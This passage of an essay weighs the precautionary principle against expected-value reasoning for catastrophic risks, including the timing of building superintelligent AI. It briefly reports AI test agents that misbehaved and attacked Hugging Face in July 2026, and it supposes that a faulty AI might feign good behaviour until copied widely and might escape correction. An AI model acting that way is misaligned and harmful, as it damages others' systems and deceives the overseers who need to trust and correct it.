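William Nordhaus, another leading economist of climate change, agreed that extreme events can matter enormously but thought Weitzman's theorem applied only in special conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) offers a test in which a town decides how far from a geological fault people may build, planning first for the worst earthquake in a century, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the tail hardly matters. If it goes to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and never settles, no best policy exists, and the problem Weitzman described arises.

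Nordhaus objected to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. If it were, the world would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Weitzman's floor on consumption avoids the infinity, but Nordhaus's objection still applies to anyone who sets the value of civilization extremely high without asking what people do about tiny risks.

He also tried to measure the tail, using income data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half over a decade in about 1 percent of cases. The exponent of the distribution was about 4.2 for all severe declines and 2.4 for the very worst. He used 3 as a round figure, which makes each further halving of income an eighth as likely as the last. He concluded that the total would be infinite only for people with a risk aversion of 4 or more, which is higher than economists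 normally observe.

I think the correct threshold is 3. At a risk aversion of 3, halving somebody's income makes an extra dollar matter eight times as much, which already cancels the eightfold fall in probability. At the exponent Nordhaus found for the very worst declines, the threshold is about 2.4. Weitzman assumed a risk aversion of 2, so the total is still finite, but the margin is much narrower than Nordhaus suggests. The data are also limited because all of these countries could still trade with others or receive aid, and there is no record of everybody collapsing at once.

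Nordhaus used an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years to argue that doubling carbon dioxide cannot cause more than about 12 degrees of warming. In the past, warming also released carbon dioxide, which makes the gas's effect look larger in the ice record than it is, so he considered 12 degrees a conservative upper limit. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, because nobody knows how bad life would be after 10 degrees of warming.

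Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem leaves policy out. If nobody could deflect the worst asteroid, the size of the loss gives no reason to change plans. A policy should be judged by how much it would reduce the expected loss. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular form. The two men still disagreed about the climate, though Nordhaus accepted that other disasters, such as asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement," might have tails fat enough to matter.

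### Fat tails and final losses

Fat tails and absorbing states are different. Fat-tailed losses have no typical size, but a society can recover from each of them. Most financial crashes are of this kind. An absorbing state is a loss that allows no recovery, and it can occur without a fat tail. Russian roulette can end in death, but it has only two outcomes, and Taleb and colleagues class two-outcome gambles as having the thinnest tails of all.

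Taleb and his coauthors use a table to sort risks into four groups. Systemic exposure with fat tails calls for precaution, while systemic exposure with thin tails is "safe but calculated." Taken literally, the table puts a game of Russian roulette in which one pull of the trigger decides the fate of all humanity in the safe group. They would surely reject that verdict, so irreversibility must be what matters here.

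The two problems do make each other worse, because a reserve gives poor protection against fat-tailed losses. For a gambler who wins 51 percent of his one-unit bets, doubling his reserve from 100 to 200 units cuts his chance of ever going bust from 1.8 percent to 0.03 percent. If loss sizes follow the pattern in the middle row of the table, doubling the reserve only halves the chance that a single loss will exceed it.

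Extinction by AI resembles roulette more than a financial crash, because the main dispute is about the probability of one outcome, and knowing the shape of a tail does little to settle it. Fat tails are more relevant to lesser harms, such as attacks by AI on computer networks, where the largest attack may do more damage than all the others combined.

### The tests applied to AI

The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the legal version of the principle to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, so the right to life obliges governments to act against a threat of extinction even though scientists disagree about its probability. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires ways to shut down some systems safely but does not directly address extinction. The duty they describe is weaker than Taleb's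 rule, since a government could fulfil it by regulating developers without demanding near-certain safety. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires. Hunt and Yampolskiy come closer to Taleb when they reject merely probabilistic confidence in a superintelligence, but they do so because they believe one would be impossible to control.

AI meets the test of spread more clearly than corn does. Millions of people may use a single model, every copy has the same flaws, and an update can reach every copy within a day. Copies can also influence one another, as OpenAI's test agents did during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Not every AI system is a systemic risk, however. If a program that reads X-rays on one hospital's computers makes mistakes, the effects are local, like those of an accident at a small reactor, and Taleb and colleagues would presumably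 leave such a program to ordinary regulation.

Irreversibility is harder to establish. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, just as nobody can recall a gene from wild plants. But a technology that cannot be withdrawn isn't necessarily ruinous. People stopped the agents in July. Ruin would require a system that could kill everyone or prevent people from ever correcting it. Researchers have described how this might happen, though they disagree widely about how likely it is. Taleb and colleagues give no comparable account of how corn could cause ruin.

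Speed matters because it takes time to notice mistakes. Taleb and colleagues write that selection can remove harmful varieties only if new ones arrive slowly enough. Farmers have at least a growing season to notice a bad crop, but computer programs act within seconds, and OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents. An AI can therefore do a great deal of harm before anybody knows the cause, even if the harm is reversible.

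Under the rule, developers would have to prove that their systems are safe. Nobody knows how to give near-certain assurance for a system more capable than any before it, because the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is higher than most acceptable levels of risk. For the most capable systems, the rule would amount to a ban until safety research improved. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, refusal would usually have the higher expected value too. The two approaches can give different answers if a developer can credibly show that the risk is one in a billion. If the future is worth a billion good years, the expected loss is one year, and a useful system's benefits might outweigh that. Taleb and colleagues never say whether one in a billion counts as near-certain safety.

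Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that keep failures local, and they approve of small-scale tinkering because people learn from small mistakes. This advice is less sweeping than a ban on all AI research. For AI, it could mean test machines without network connections, different models for different critical services, and limited releases before wide ones. The July incident is worrying by this standard because several barriers failed. Taleb and colleagues also distrust new interventions meant to prevent a danger, because they think these tend to create new dangers. This would count against building a well-behaved superintelligence to protect people from other superintelligences.

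### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb's recent public remarks about AI have concerned investments. When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that it could build capable AI cheaply, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply. Fortune (2025) reported that Taleb called the fall "very little" given the risks in the industry.

In February 2026 Taleb predicted bankruptcies among software companies. *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility* (Kniazhevich, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg somebody would make a lot of money from AI, though not necessarily today's leaders, and that markets were underpricing the risk of a large fall. He was speaking at an event hosted by Universa Investments, a fund he advises that profits from market crashes, so he has an interest in the subject. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)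 lists the warning in its database of AI incidents as an "AI hazard" under economic harm (*Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies*, OECD, 2026). The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the listing is not an estimate of the probability of ruin.

Taleb returned to the theme in October 2026, when he said that naive investors were buying anything connected with AI, although the pioneers of a technology rarely profit from it. Apple helped to create the personal computer market but later came close to bankruptcy, and IBM took the lead and then had a crisis too (InternetUA, *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ*, 2026, in Ukrainian).

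None of these remarks is about extinction, and they do not show whether Taleb would apply his rule to AI. A software company that goes bankrupt is ruined, but its customers and competitors carry on. Under the 2014 rule, its failure is a local harm, the kind that Taleb and colleagues think societies should tolerate and learn from.

Others have used Taleb's ideas in the debate about extinction. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes a passage from *The Black Swan* in which a Stone Age thinker has to forecast the future for the tribe's chief planner but cannot predict the wheel without already knowing how to make one. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had argued that forecasts of machines smarter than people by 2030 are baseless because nobody can say which operations would produce them. Häggström replies that by the same standard, nobody could ever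 have expected any invention before somebody knew how to build it, yet people keep inventing things.

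## The objection that ruin-based precaution forbids too much

Critics of ruin-based precaution object that the rule, if people followed it consistently, would forbid nearly everything, including the precautions it recommends. They rarely deny that extinction would be terrible. Most replies weaken the rule, so the question is how much of it remains.

### Tiny chances in everything

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses that the first vaccination had a 1 in 100 billion chance of creating a germ that killed everybody. If ruin is infinitely bad, even that chance was reason enough to forbid the vaccination. The same reasoning would forbid scratching one's nose, since nobody can prove that the chance of it setting off a worldwide disaster is exactly zero.

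Taleb and colleagues expected this objection. Some critics say the rule would keep people from ever crossing the road, and Taleb and colleagues reply that a pedestrian looks first and that his mistake does not spread. Others point out that nobody has disproved the Loch Ness monster, and the reply is that a real monster could hurt only people at the lake. These are good answers about dangers to one person or one place, but the nose-scratcher's supposed danger is to the whole world. Taleb and colleagues answer him that nature has gone through trillions of small variations a day for 3 billion years and is still here.

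A trillion variations a day for 3 billion years is about 10^24 trials. By the rule of three, the chance that any given trial causes ruin is probably below 3 in 10^24. Even if eight billion people scratched their noses a hundred times a day, the total risk would be less than one in a billion a year. That is a good reason to ignore the risk, but it is still above zero, and multiplying it by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. The answer works only for someone willing to ignore small enough probabilities.

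In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the neurologist Steven Novella imagines an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one in a trillion chance of making a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would go ahead. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last a billion years, with eight billion people alive at any time. The expected loss from the experiment is then 8 million years of life, or 100,000 lives of eighty years. Alexander says that diseases caused by fossil-fuel pollution kill tens of thousands of people a year, so fusion would probably make up the loss within a few decades.

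### Infinite stakes

If ruin counts as an infinite loss, any nonzero chance of it gives an infinite expected loss. A government that took this literally would have no reason to prefer a project with a 1 in 10^20 chance of ruin to one with an even chance.

Defenders can fix this and still give ruin a special status by ranking options by their chance of ruin and letting benefits decide only between options whose chances are equal. This rule favors the safer project, but it would also require the government to give up all of modern medicine to reduce the chance of ruin from 2 in 10^20 to 1 in 10^20.

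Treating the stakes as very large but finite avoids both problems. If a population of eight billion would otherwise last a billion years, a 1 in 10^20 chance of extinction means an expected loss of about a month of one person's life, while an even chance means an expected loss of 4 billion billion years of life. One reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog argued that Taleb and colleagues were already committed to a finite loss, because they call a human life bounded in their reply about crossing the road. The reader reasoned that if every life contains a limited amount of good, so do all lives together, and ruin only stops the total from growing. This follows if the number of future people is finite, an assumption Wilkinson questions.

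Taleb and colleagues also rely on finite stakes when they defend the public against the charge of overreacting to small probabilities. They write that people should multiply probability by consequence, and that a strong reaction makes sense when the product is large. The product can be large for one risk and small for another only if the loss is finite.

### Ruin on both sides

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all." Every option creates some risk, so the principle forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between. One of his examples, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is arsenic in American drinking water, which in the worst case might have killed over 100 people a year under the limit then in force. But a stricter limit makes water more expensive,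 which leaves poor households with less to spend on food and medicine. *Laws of Fear* (Sunstein 2005) extends the argument to global warming, terrorism and genetic engineering.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This answers the arsenic example, since neither limit could end humanity and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can decide between them. But in some cases both action and precaution could lead to ruin. The psychologist Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, warns that an overcautious civilization might block a risky technology that it needed to avoid extinction. Alan Forrester makes a similar point in Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*. He uses the physicist David Deutsch's argument that precaution assumes existing knowledge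 is basically safe, when it is full of mistakes that people need new knowledge to correct. The ability to alter genes, for example, might help to stop something like the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60 percent of Europe's population.

Taleb and colleagues distrust new interventions against a threat and prefer to remove its source. This is sensible for natural hazards, because the risk from them is small and waiting a century for a better asteroid defence adds little danger. It is less convincing for dangers that people have already created. Nuclear arsenals and engineered viruses have no long record of safety, and refusing a new technology leaves them in place.

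The philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportionate: a version of the precautionary principle must not rule out the remedy it recommends, and among remedies that pass this test, cheaper ones are better. A standard of evidence that counts every conceivable danger fails the test, because every remedy has conceivable dangers too. If ruin is plausible on only one side, the standard can be raised until it covers the original danger but not the remedy. If ruin is plausible on both sides, the two probabilities have to be compared.

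### The missing control group

The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, compares the case against modified crops to an experiment without a control. The relevant figure is how much riskier they are than the farming they would replace. Suppose ordinary farming has a 10 in 10 million chance each year of a crop failure that nobody survives. If modified varieties halve that chance and add a new danger of 1 in 10 million, planting them cuts the total to 6 in 10 million. A rule based only on the new danger would still forbid them. Novella adds that feeding seven billion people already uses land, fertilizer and pesticides, and that banning modified crops would mean relying more on other methods.

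Taleb and colleagues do compare the two when they argue that traditional breeding is safer. This is the right kind of answer, but it depends on biology, and they dismiss demands for expertise in plants as the "carpenter fallacy", since nobody asks a carpenter to work out the odds at roulette. Several of Gelman's readers replied that a carpenter can help tell whether the wheel is fair.

Taleb and colleagues' own account of fragility also does not settle whether an escaped gene would do lasting damage, which only knowledge of plants can show. A coffee cup survives millions of small earthquakes because shocks below a certain size do it no lasting damage, and they say the same is true of anything that has lasted. Novella uses the same idea against them, arguing that a hundred falls from one foot do not add up to one fall from a hundred feet, and that invasive species, which he considers far riskier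 than modified crops, devastate ecosystems without destroying them.

Lusk also applies the argument from repeated exposure to benefits. If modified crops have a small chance every year of producing something wonderful, they will eventually do so, and by the same reasoning everybody should promote them. The parody is not quite fair, because ruin cancels all later benefits, whereas a benefit prevents later ruin only if it lowers the hazard. But it shows that the certainty of eventual ruin cannot settle the matter until somebody has counted what people would gain in the meantime.

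### Harm done by precaution

In the passage that prompted Alexander's post, Scott Aaronson describes the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were saving the world. By subjecting reactors to more bureaucracy and raising their cost, he argues, they increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and created the conditions for today's climate change. Alexander agrees, and thinks that expanding nuclear power at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls while saving tens of thousands of lives a year. He sees the same pattern in the ethics boards that delay medical research and the reviews that block new housing.

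Taleb and colleagues can say that the activists misapplied precaution, since a meltdown is a regional disaster. They warn that overreacting to a local danger is like "undergoing dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth." But they exempt only small numbers of reactors. Replacing fossil fuels would have taken a great many, so their rule might have blocked the programme whose absence Aaronson regrets.

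Alexander's reply about AI is better. Besides his argument from bet size, he points out that exaggerated fears of progress in the past do not excuse every project. Nobody would have let Osama bin Laden run a supervirus laboratory on that basis. A faulty reactor fails in predictable ways, but a faulty AI might pretend to work well until there were millions of copies. The nuclear case does show that false alarms can kill people, so a defender of precaution has to take them into account.

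### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claims to prove that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the argument and then argues against it.

Peterson starts from a version of the precautionary principle so weak that he thinks every supporter must accept it. If two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the one less likely to be fatal, provided the chances are not negligible and differ by enough. He adds three conditions: people can rank all acts consistently; an act that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens is never worse; and when ordinary benefits become less likely, some cut in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

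Suppose plan A has a 60 percent chance of a large benefit, a 39 percent chance of a small one and a 1 percent chance of ruin. Moving 40 percentage points from the large benefit to the small one makes the plan worse. By the last condition, some reduction in the chance of ruin, say to 0.5 percent, makes up for this loss. The result is plan B, with chances of 20, 79.5 and 0.5 percent, which is exactly as good as A. But under precaution, B is better than A, because it is half as likely to end in ruin. Ignoring negligible chances does not avoid the contradiction, since Peterson's version already ignores them.

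Boyer-Kassem objects that the trade-off condition assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe, which supporters of precaution deny. Peterson introduced the condition in that paper. Peterson's version of precaution is also odd because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so it would prefer an act with ten separate 1 percent chances of ruin to an act with a single 2 percent chance. The proof also requires a list of possible outcomes. Nobody had such a list when chemists introduced the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and many supporters of precaution think it matters most in such cases.

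*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends Peterson's results to people who cannot compare every likelihood or every value. One of its new theorems needs only two assumptions, one of which is that precaution allows both of two acts if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Supporters of precaution can easily reject this assumption and let benefits decide between the acts, as Stewart acknowledges. The other theorem does not rely on this assumption.

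The rule that ranks options by their chance of ruin and uses benefits only to break ties is consistent. It meets all of Peterson's conditions except the trade-off condition, so logic alone cannot refute it. Stefánsson (2018) draws a similar lesson in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, where his impossibility results illustrate how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. He thinks the right conclusion to draw from them depends on a person's other commitments. Anyone who would not give up medicine for a 1 in 10^20 reduction in risk has to allow trade-offs somewhere.

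### Where to set the bar

One way to allow them is to apply the rule only to risks that pass some threshold. Boyer-Kassem quotes a version that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. Another of Gelman's readers suggested that the burden of proof should shift only once some minimum of evidence supports a suspected risk, since cranks believe anything might cause anything. A third pointed out that nuclear scientists underrated the risks of radiation for years, partly because their careers depended on the work. Gelman himself is sceptical of arguments from the burden of proof, but he agrees that risks which affect everyone at once need different treatment from car crashes.

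The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out to be healthy because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. For AI that could threaten the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the risk people can ignore. But a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people is still 800 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born, so by his principle the limit should probably be much lower.

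Price's principle implies that a risk is worth running when the probability of disaster is below B/L, where B is the benefit of running the risk and L is the loss if the disaster happens. A fixed probability threshold can therefore allow risks that aren't worth running and forbid ones that are. On the assumptions used for the fusion experiment, a limit of one in a billion would allow a new flavour of toothpaste with a risk just under the limit, despite an expected loss of nearly 100 million lifetimes, and forbid a cure for cancer with a risk just above it.

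The threshold also has to apply to the whole series of exposures, not to each one separately. The people who estimate the risk should have nothing to gain from a low estimate. Before Challenger, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's eventual record was close to the engineers' figure.

### Policy without probabilities

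The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the precautionary rule and the calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 percent estimate for nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle it. They consider the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals speculative. An expected-value calculation can include this distinction, since research is worth more when it can give a definite answer.

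They object to calculation because there are no similar past events to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe from, and no precise model of how one would happen. Personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and it is uncertain whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might keep it from terrorists, for example, but a flaw in one model would then affect every product that relied on it. They also think that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help whichever view is right, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

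A follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but calls for a stronger justification for restrictions based on harm that has not happened. Price instead puts the heavier burden of proof on whoever dismisses the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This suits most of the dangers they discuss and resembles Taleb's advice to keep failures local, but nobody can adapt after extinction. They concede that some of their proposals, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. This works only if the danger becomes visible while people can still change course, so they too need to judge how likely sudden ruin is.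 They expect a badly behaved system to fail early tests and be shut down immediately. OpenAI's agents did misbehave during tests in July 2026, but the company was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to them.

### Five cases

The table applies three rules to five choices. The threshold is a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin by some plausible route. For expected value, a good future that lasts twice as long counts as twice as valuable.

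| Choice | Refuse any chance of ruin | Refuse plausible chances above one in a billion | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more nuclear plant | Refuse | Allow, because a meltdown stays regional | Build if it does less harm than the alternatives |
| A new vaccine | Refuse | Allow after ordinary trials | Use if the lives saved outweigh the side effects and any tiny chance of ruin |
| A modified crop | Refuse | Allow with checks, unless somebody describes a plausible route to global ruin | Grow if it does better than the farming it replaces |
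| Building superintelligent AI | Refuse | Refuse until the risk is far lower | At a 3 percent risk, build only if success makes the future over 3.1 percent better |
| Never building it | Refuse | Refuse if AI would have prevented a larger-than-threshold risk | Never build if the losses from going without it are smaller than the risk |

The rule in the second column forbids everything, including both options in the last two rows, so it gives no guidance. Taleb and colleagues do not follow it. Their verdicts are closer to those in the third column, except on crops.

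Expected-value reasoning sets a stricter standard for vaccines than it seems to. At Alexander's risk of 1 in 100 billion, the first vaccination had an expected loss of a million eighty-year lives, on the same assumptions as for the fusion experiment. Vaccination has saved far more than that, but a remedy for a mild rash would not have been worth the same risk.

The 3 percent figure for AI comes from forecasts published in 2023, which Mandel summarizes. It is the median AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, gave 0.38 percent. For nuclear technology, the medians were 0.55 percent among nuclear experts and 0.074 percent among superforecasters. All four figures are at least hundreds of thousands of times the threshold. If a superintelligence could remove the nuclear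 danger, the threshold version would forbid both building it and doing without it. The forecasts give some guidance in choosing, since both groups put the risk from AI at about five times the nuclear risk. But that comparison covers only the period to 2100, and Bostrom counts the lives a superintelligence might save as lost if one is never built.

A threshold version of the precautionary rule survives the objections only if it treats the stakes as finite, lowers the probability of ruin it tolerates as the disaster grows and raises it as the benefit grows, and compares the risks of acting with the risks of refusing. This version gives the same recommendations as expected value whenever people have usable estimates. When they don't, it differs by putting the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Expected value can justify that default for superintelligence, because people can reverse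 a mistaken delay by building later but cannot reverse extinction. The justification weakens if delay also carries a serious risk of ruin, or if the people waiting would die before the benefits arrived.

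## When to build advanced AI: background risks against the risk of the transition

People who refuse a dangerous technology stay exposed to everything else that could destroy them. If a superintelligence would protect humanity from those other dangers, delaying it prolongs the exposure, so it makes sense to ask when to build one as well as whether to.

### Two ways for time to matter

Delay affects state risks and transition risks differently. Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord discussed it in *The Precipice* (2020).

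A state risk grows with every year of delay. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a certain size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. A transition risk comes with a single change and does not automatically grow with time. It falls if people spend ten years learning how a system behaves before they switch it on, but it may rise if they spend those years building faster computers and learn nothing about safety.

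The same page links state risks with natural dangers and transition risks with human-made ones. This is only roughly right, because the risk of nuclear war is human-made but accumulates every year.

### The best date to launch

Let h be the yearly hazard of extinction from everything except AI. Somebody can launch a superintelligence at any date. With probability P the launch kills everyone, and otherwise the superintelligence removes all later risk. Safety research makes P fall at a proportional rate k per year. The chance that humanity survives t years of waiting and then the launch is

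S = e^(−ht) × (1 − P).

Each further year of waiting costs a share h of this chance. It also raises 1 − P by kP, which is a gain of kP/(1 − P) in proportion. Waiting pays for as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

kP/(1 − P) = h, which gives P = h/(k + h).

If the launch risk is already below this level, nobody should wait.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, which makes k about 0.105. If the other dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year, the best plan is to wait 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 percent. If they add up to 1 percent a year, the best plan is to wait 8 years, until the launch risk is about 9 percent. The first row of the table uses Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a century for natural dangers alone.

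| Yearly hazard from everything else | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Years of waiting | Chance of surviving (80% if launched today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 94 | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 | 96% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 | 84% |
| 3% | 22% (already below it) | 0 | 80% |

Binder published this model in 2021, and Bostrom lists it among the forerunners of his own work on timing.

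The answer depends as much on the pace of safety research as on the other dangers. Suppose the launch risk started at 20 percent and fell by only 1 percent of its value a year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it would be best to wait 79 years, until the launch risk was 9 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, it would be best to launch at once, because the other dangers would build up faster than research could make the launch safer.

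If the background hazard never falls below some positive minimum, extinction is certain without advanced AI, so even a launch that is almost sure to fail is eventually worth trying. Anyone who expects humanity to leave its time of perils by other means, such as better institutions, has no reason to accept this conclusion.

The formula also shows why a government might launch too early without being reckless. Suppose a government faces a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, while humanity as a whole faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. If the government cares only about its own survival, it will launch after 8 years, when the launch risk is almost 9 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving would then be 91 percent, compared with 96 percent if everybody waited the full 29 years. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk to 8 percent would lead this government to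 launch immediately, so publishing the technique could do harm if the government would otherwise have agreed to wait.

### Jones: how long to run a risky technology

According to Bostrom's summary, the economist Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction while it runs. This makes the risk a state risk, rather than the risk of a single launch that people either survive or don't. A planner decides how long to run the AI before stopping, and the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

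In a simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, consumption would otherwise not grow, and each year of running AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Running it for another year raises consumption in every later year by 10 percent, but brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years. Running AI is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

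Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar matters half as much when consumption doubles, and a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption after 40 years of growth. The planner should stop then, when the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. If an extra dollar instead matters a quarter as much after each doubling, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of 4.4 percent, even though growth and the annual risk are the same.

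Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same sort of good that extinction would take away.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom builds his 2026 paper on that gain in years of life. He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette because it treats not playing as safe. He instead compares the decision to that of a patient with advanced heart disease, who will probably die within months if he does nothing, could die on the operating table, and may live for many years if the operation succeeds. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but he might die first.

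The paper's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Superintelligence might cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, which would give an average of 1,400 more years. If P is the probability that launching kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any P below 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

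A choice of date gives lower limits. In Bostrom's model everyone dies at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and at a rate m₁ of 0.07 percent after a successful one. The best moment to launch is when

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This is Binder's formula with a person's own death in place of human extinction, minus a term for the deaths that continue after the launch. If the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a launch risk of 18.6 percent, which takes eight months to reach.

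Very fast and very slow safety research both favor an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value a year, people should launch at once, because most of them would die before the improvement amounted to much. At 10 percent a year they should wait 9.4 years, at 50 percent 3.9 years, and at 99 percent about a year, since by then the job is done. (One entry in the paper's table looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls 1 percent a year it has a wait of 14.3 years, but the paper's own formula gives 31.)

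Bostrom then makes the calculation more realistic in several steps. The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What people value | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
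| Life after the launch is twice as good | launch at once | launch at once | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the last | launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting favors a later launch because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries people hope to gain, while the danger of dying soon stays nearly as important. Better lives after the launch favor an earlier one, but only up to a point. With a discount rate of 3 percent, even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching at once if the launch risk were above 34 percent and falling by 10 percent a year.

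The waits are short largely because of the assumption that one person in forty dies each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or one person in 130. Both rates can be true because most people now alive will die decades from now, but only deaths during the wait matter when choosing the date. With the actual death rate, the wait for the launch that starts at 20 percent is about eleven years instead of eight months. It would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

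### Who among the living should want to wait

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If they care only about living longer, they gain nothing from a launch this year and should wait for safer systems, at least until ageing raises their risk of death. Someone with ten years left should accept a launch at any risk below about 48 percent, assuming the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year.

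Bostrom notes this conflict and argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst-off should launch advanced AI sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. One objection is that people who reach 70 have had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom responds with a survey of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

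Medical advances made without superintelligence could change the best time to build it. If treatments against ageing cut the death rate by 90 percent, the wait in the simple model would grow from eight months to about 24 years. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could push the best date back considerably. Several readers complained that he treats it as a minor case and never estimates its probability, although his argument for hurrying depends on there being no other way to save people now alive.

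### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build a system with general human-level ability, then pause briefly before releasing it widely. During the pause, researchers can study the real system and use its abilities in their research, whereas earlier they can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and it can be worth hurrying through the earlier stage to reach it sooner.

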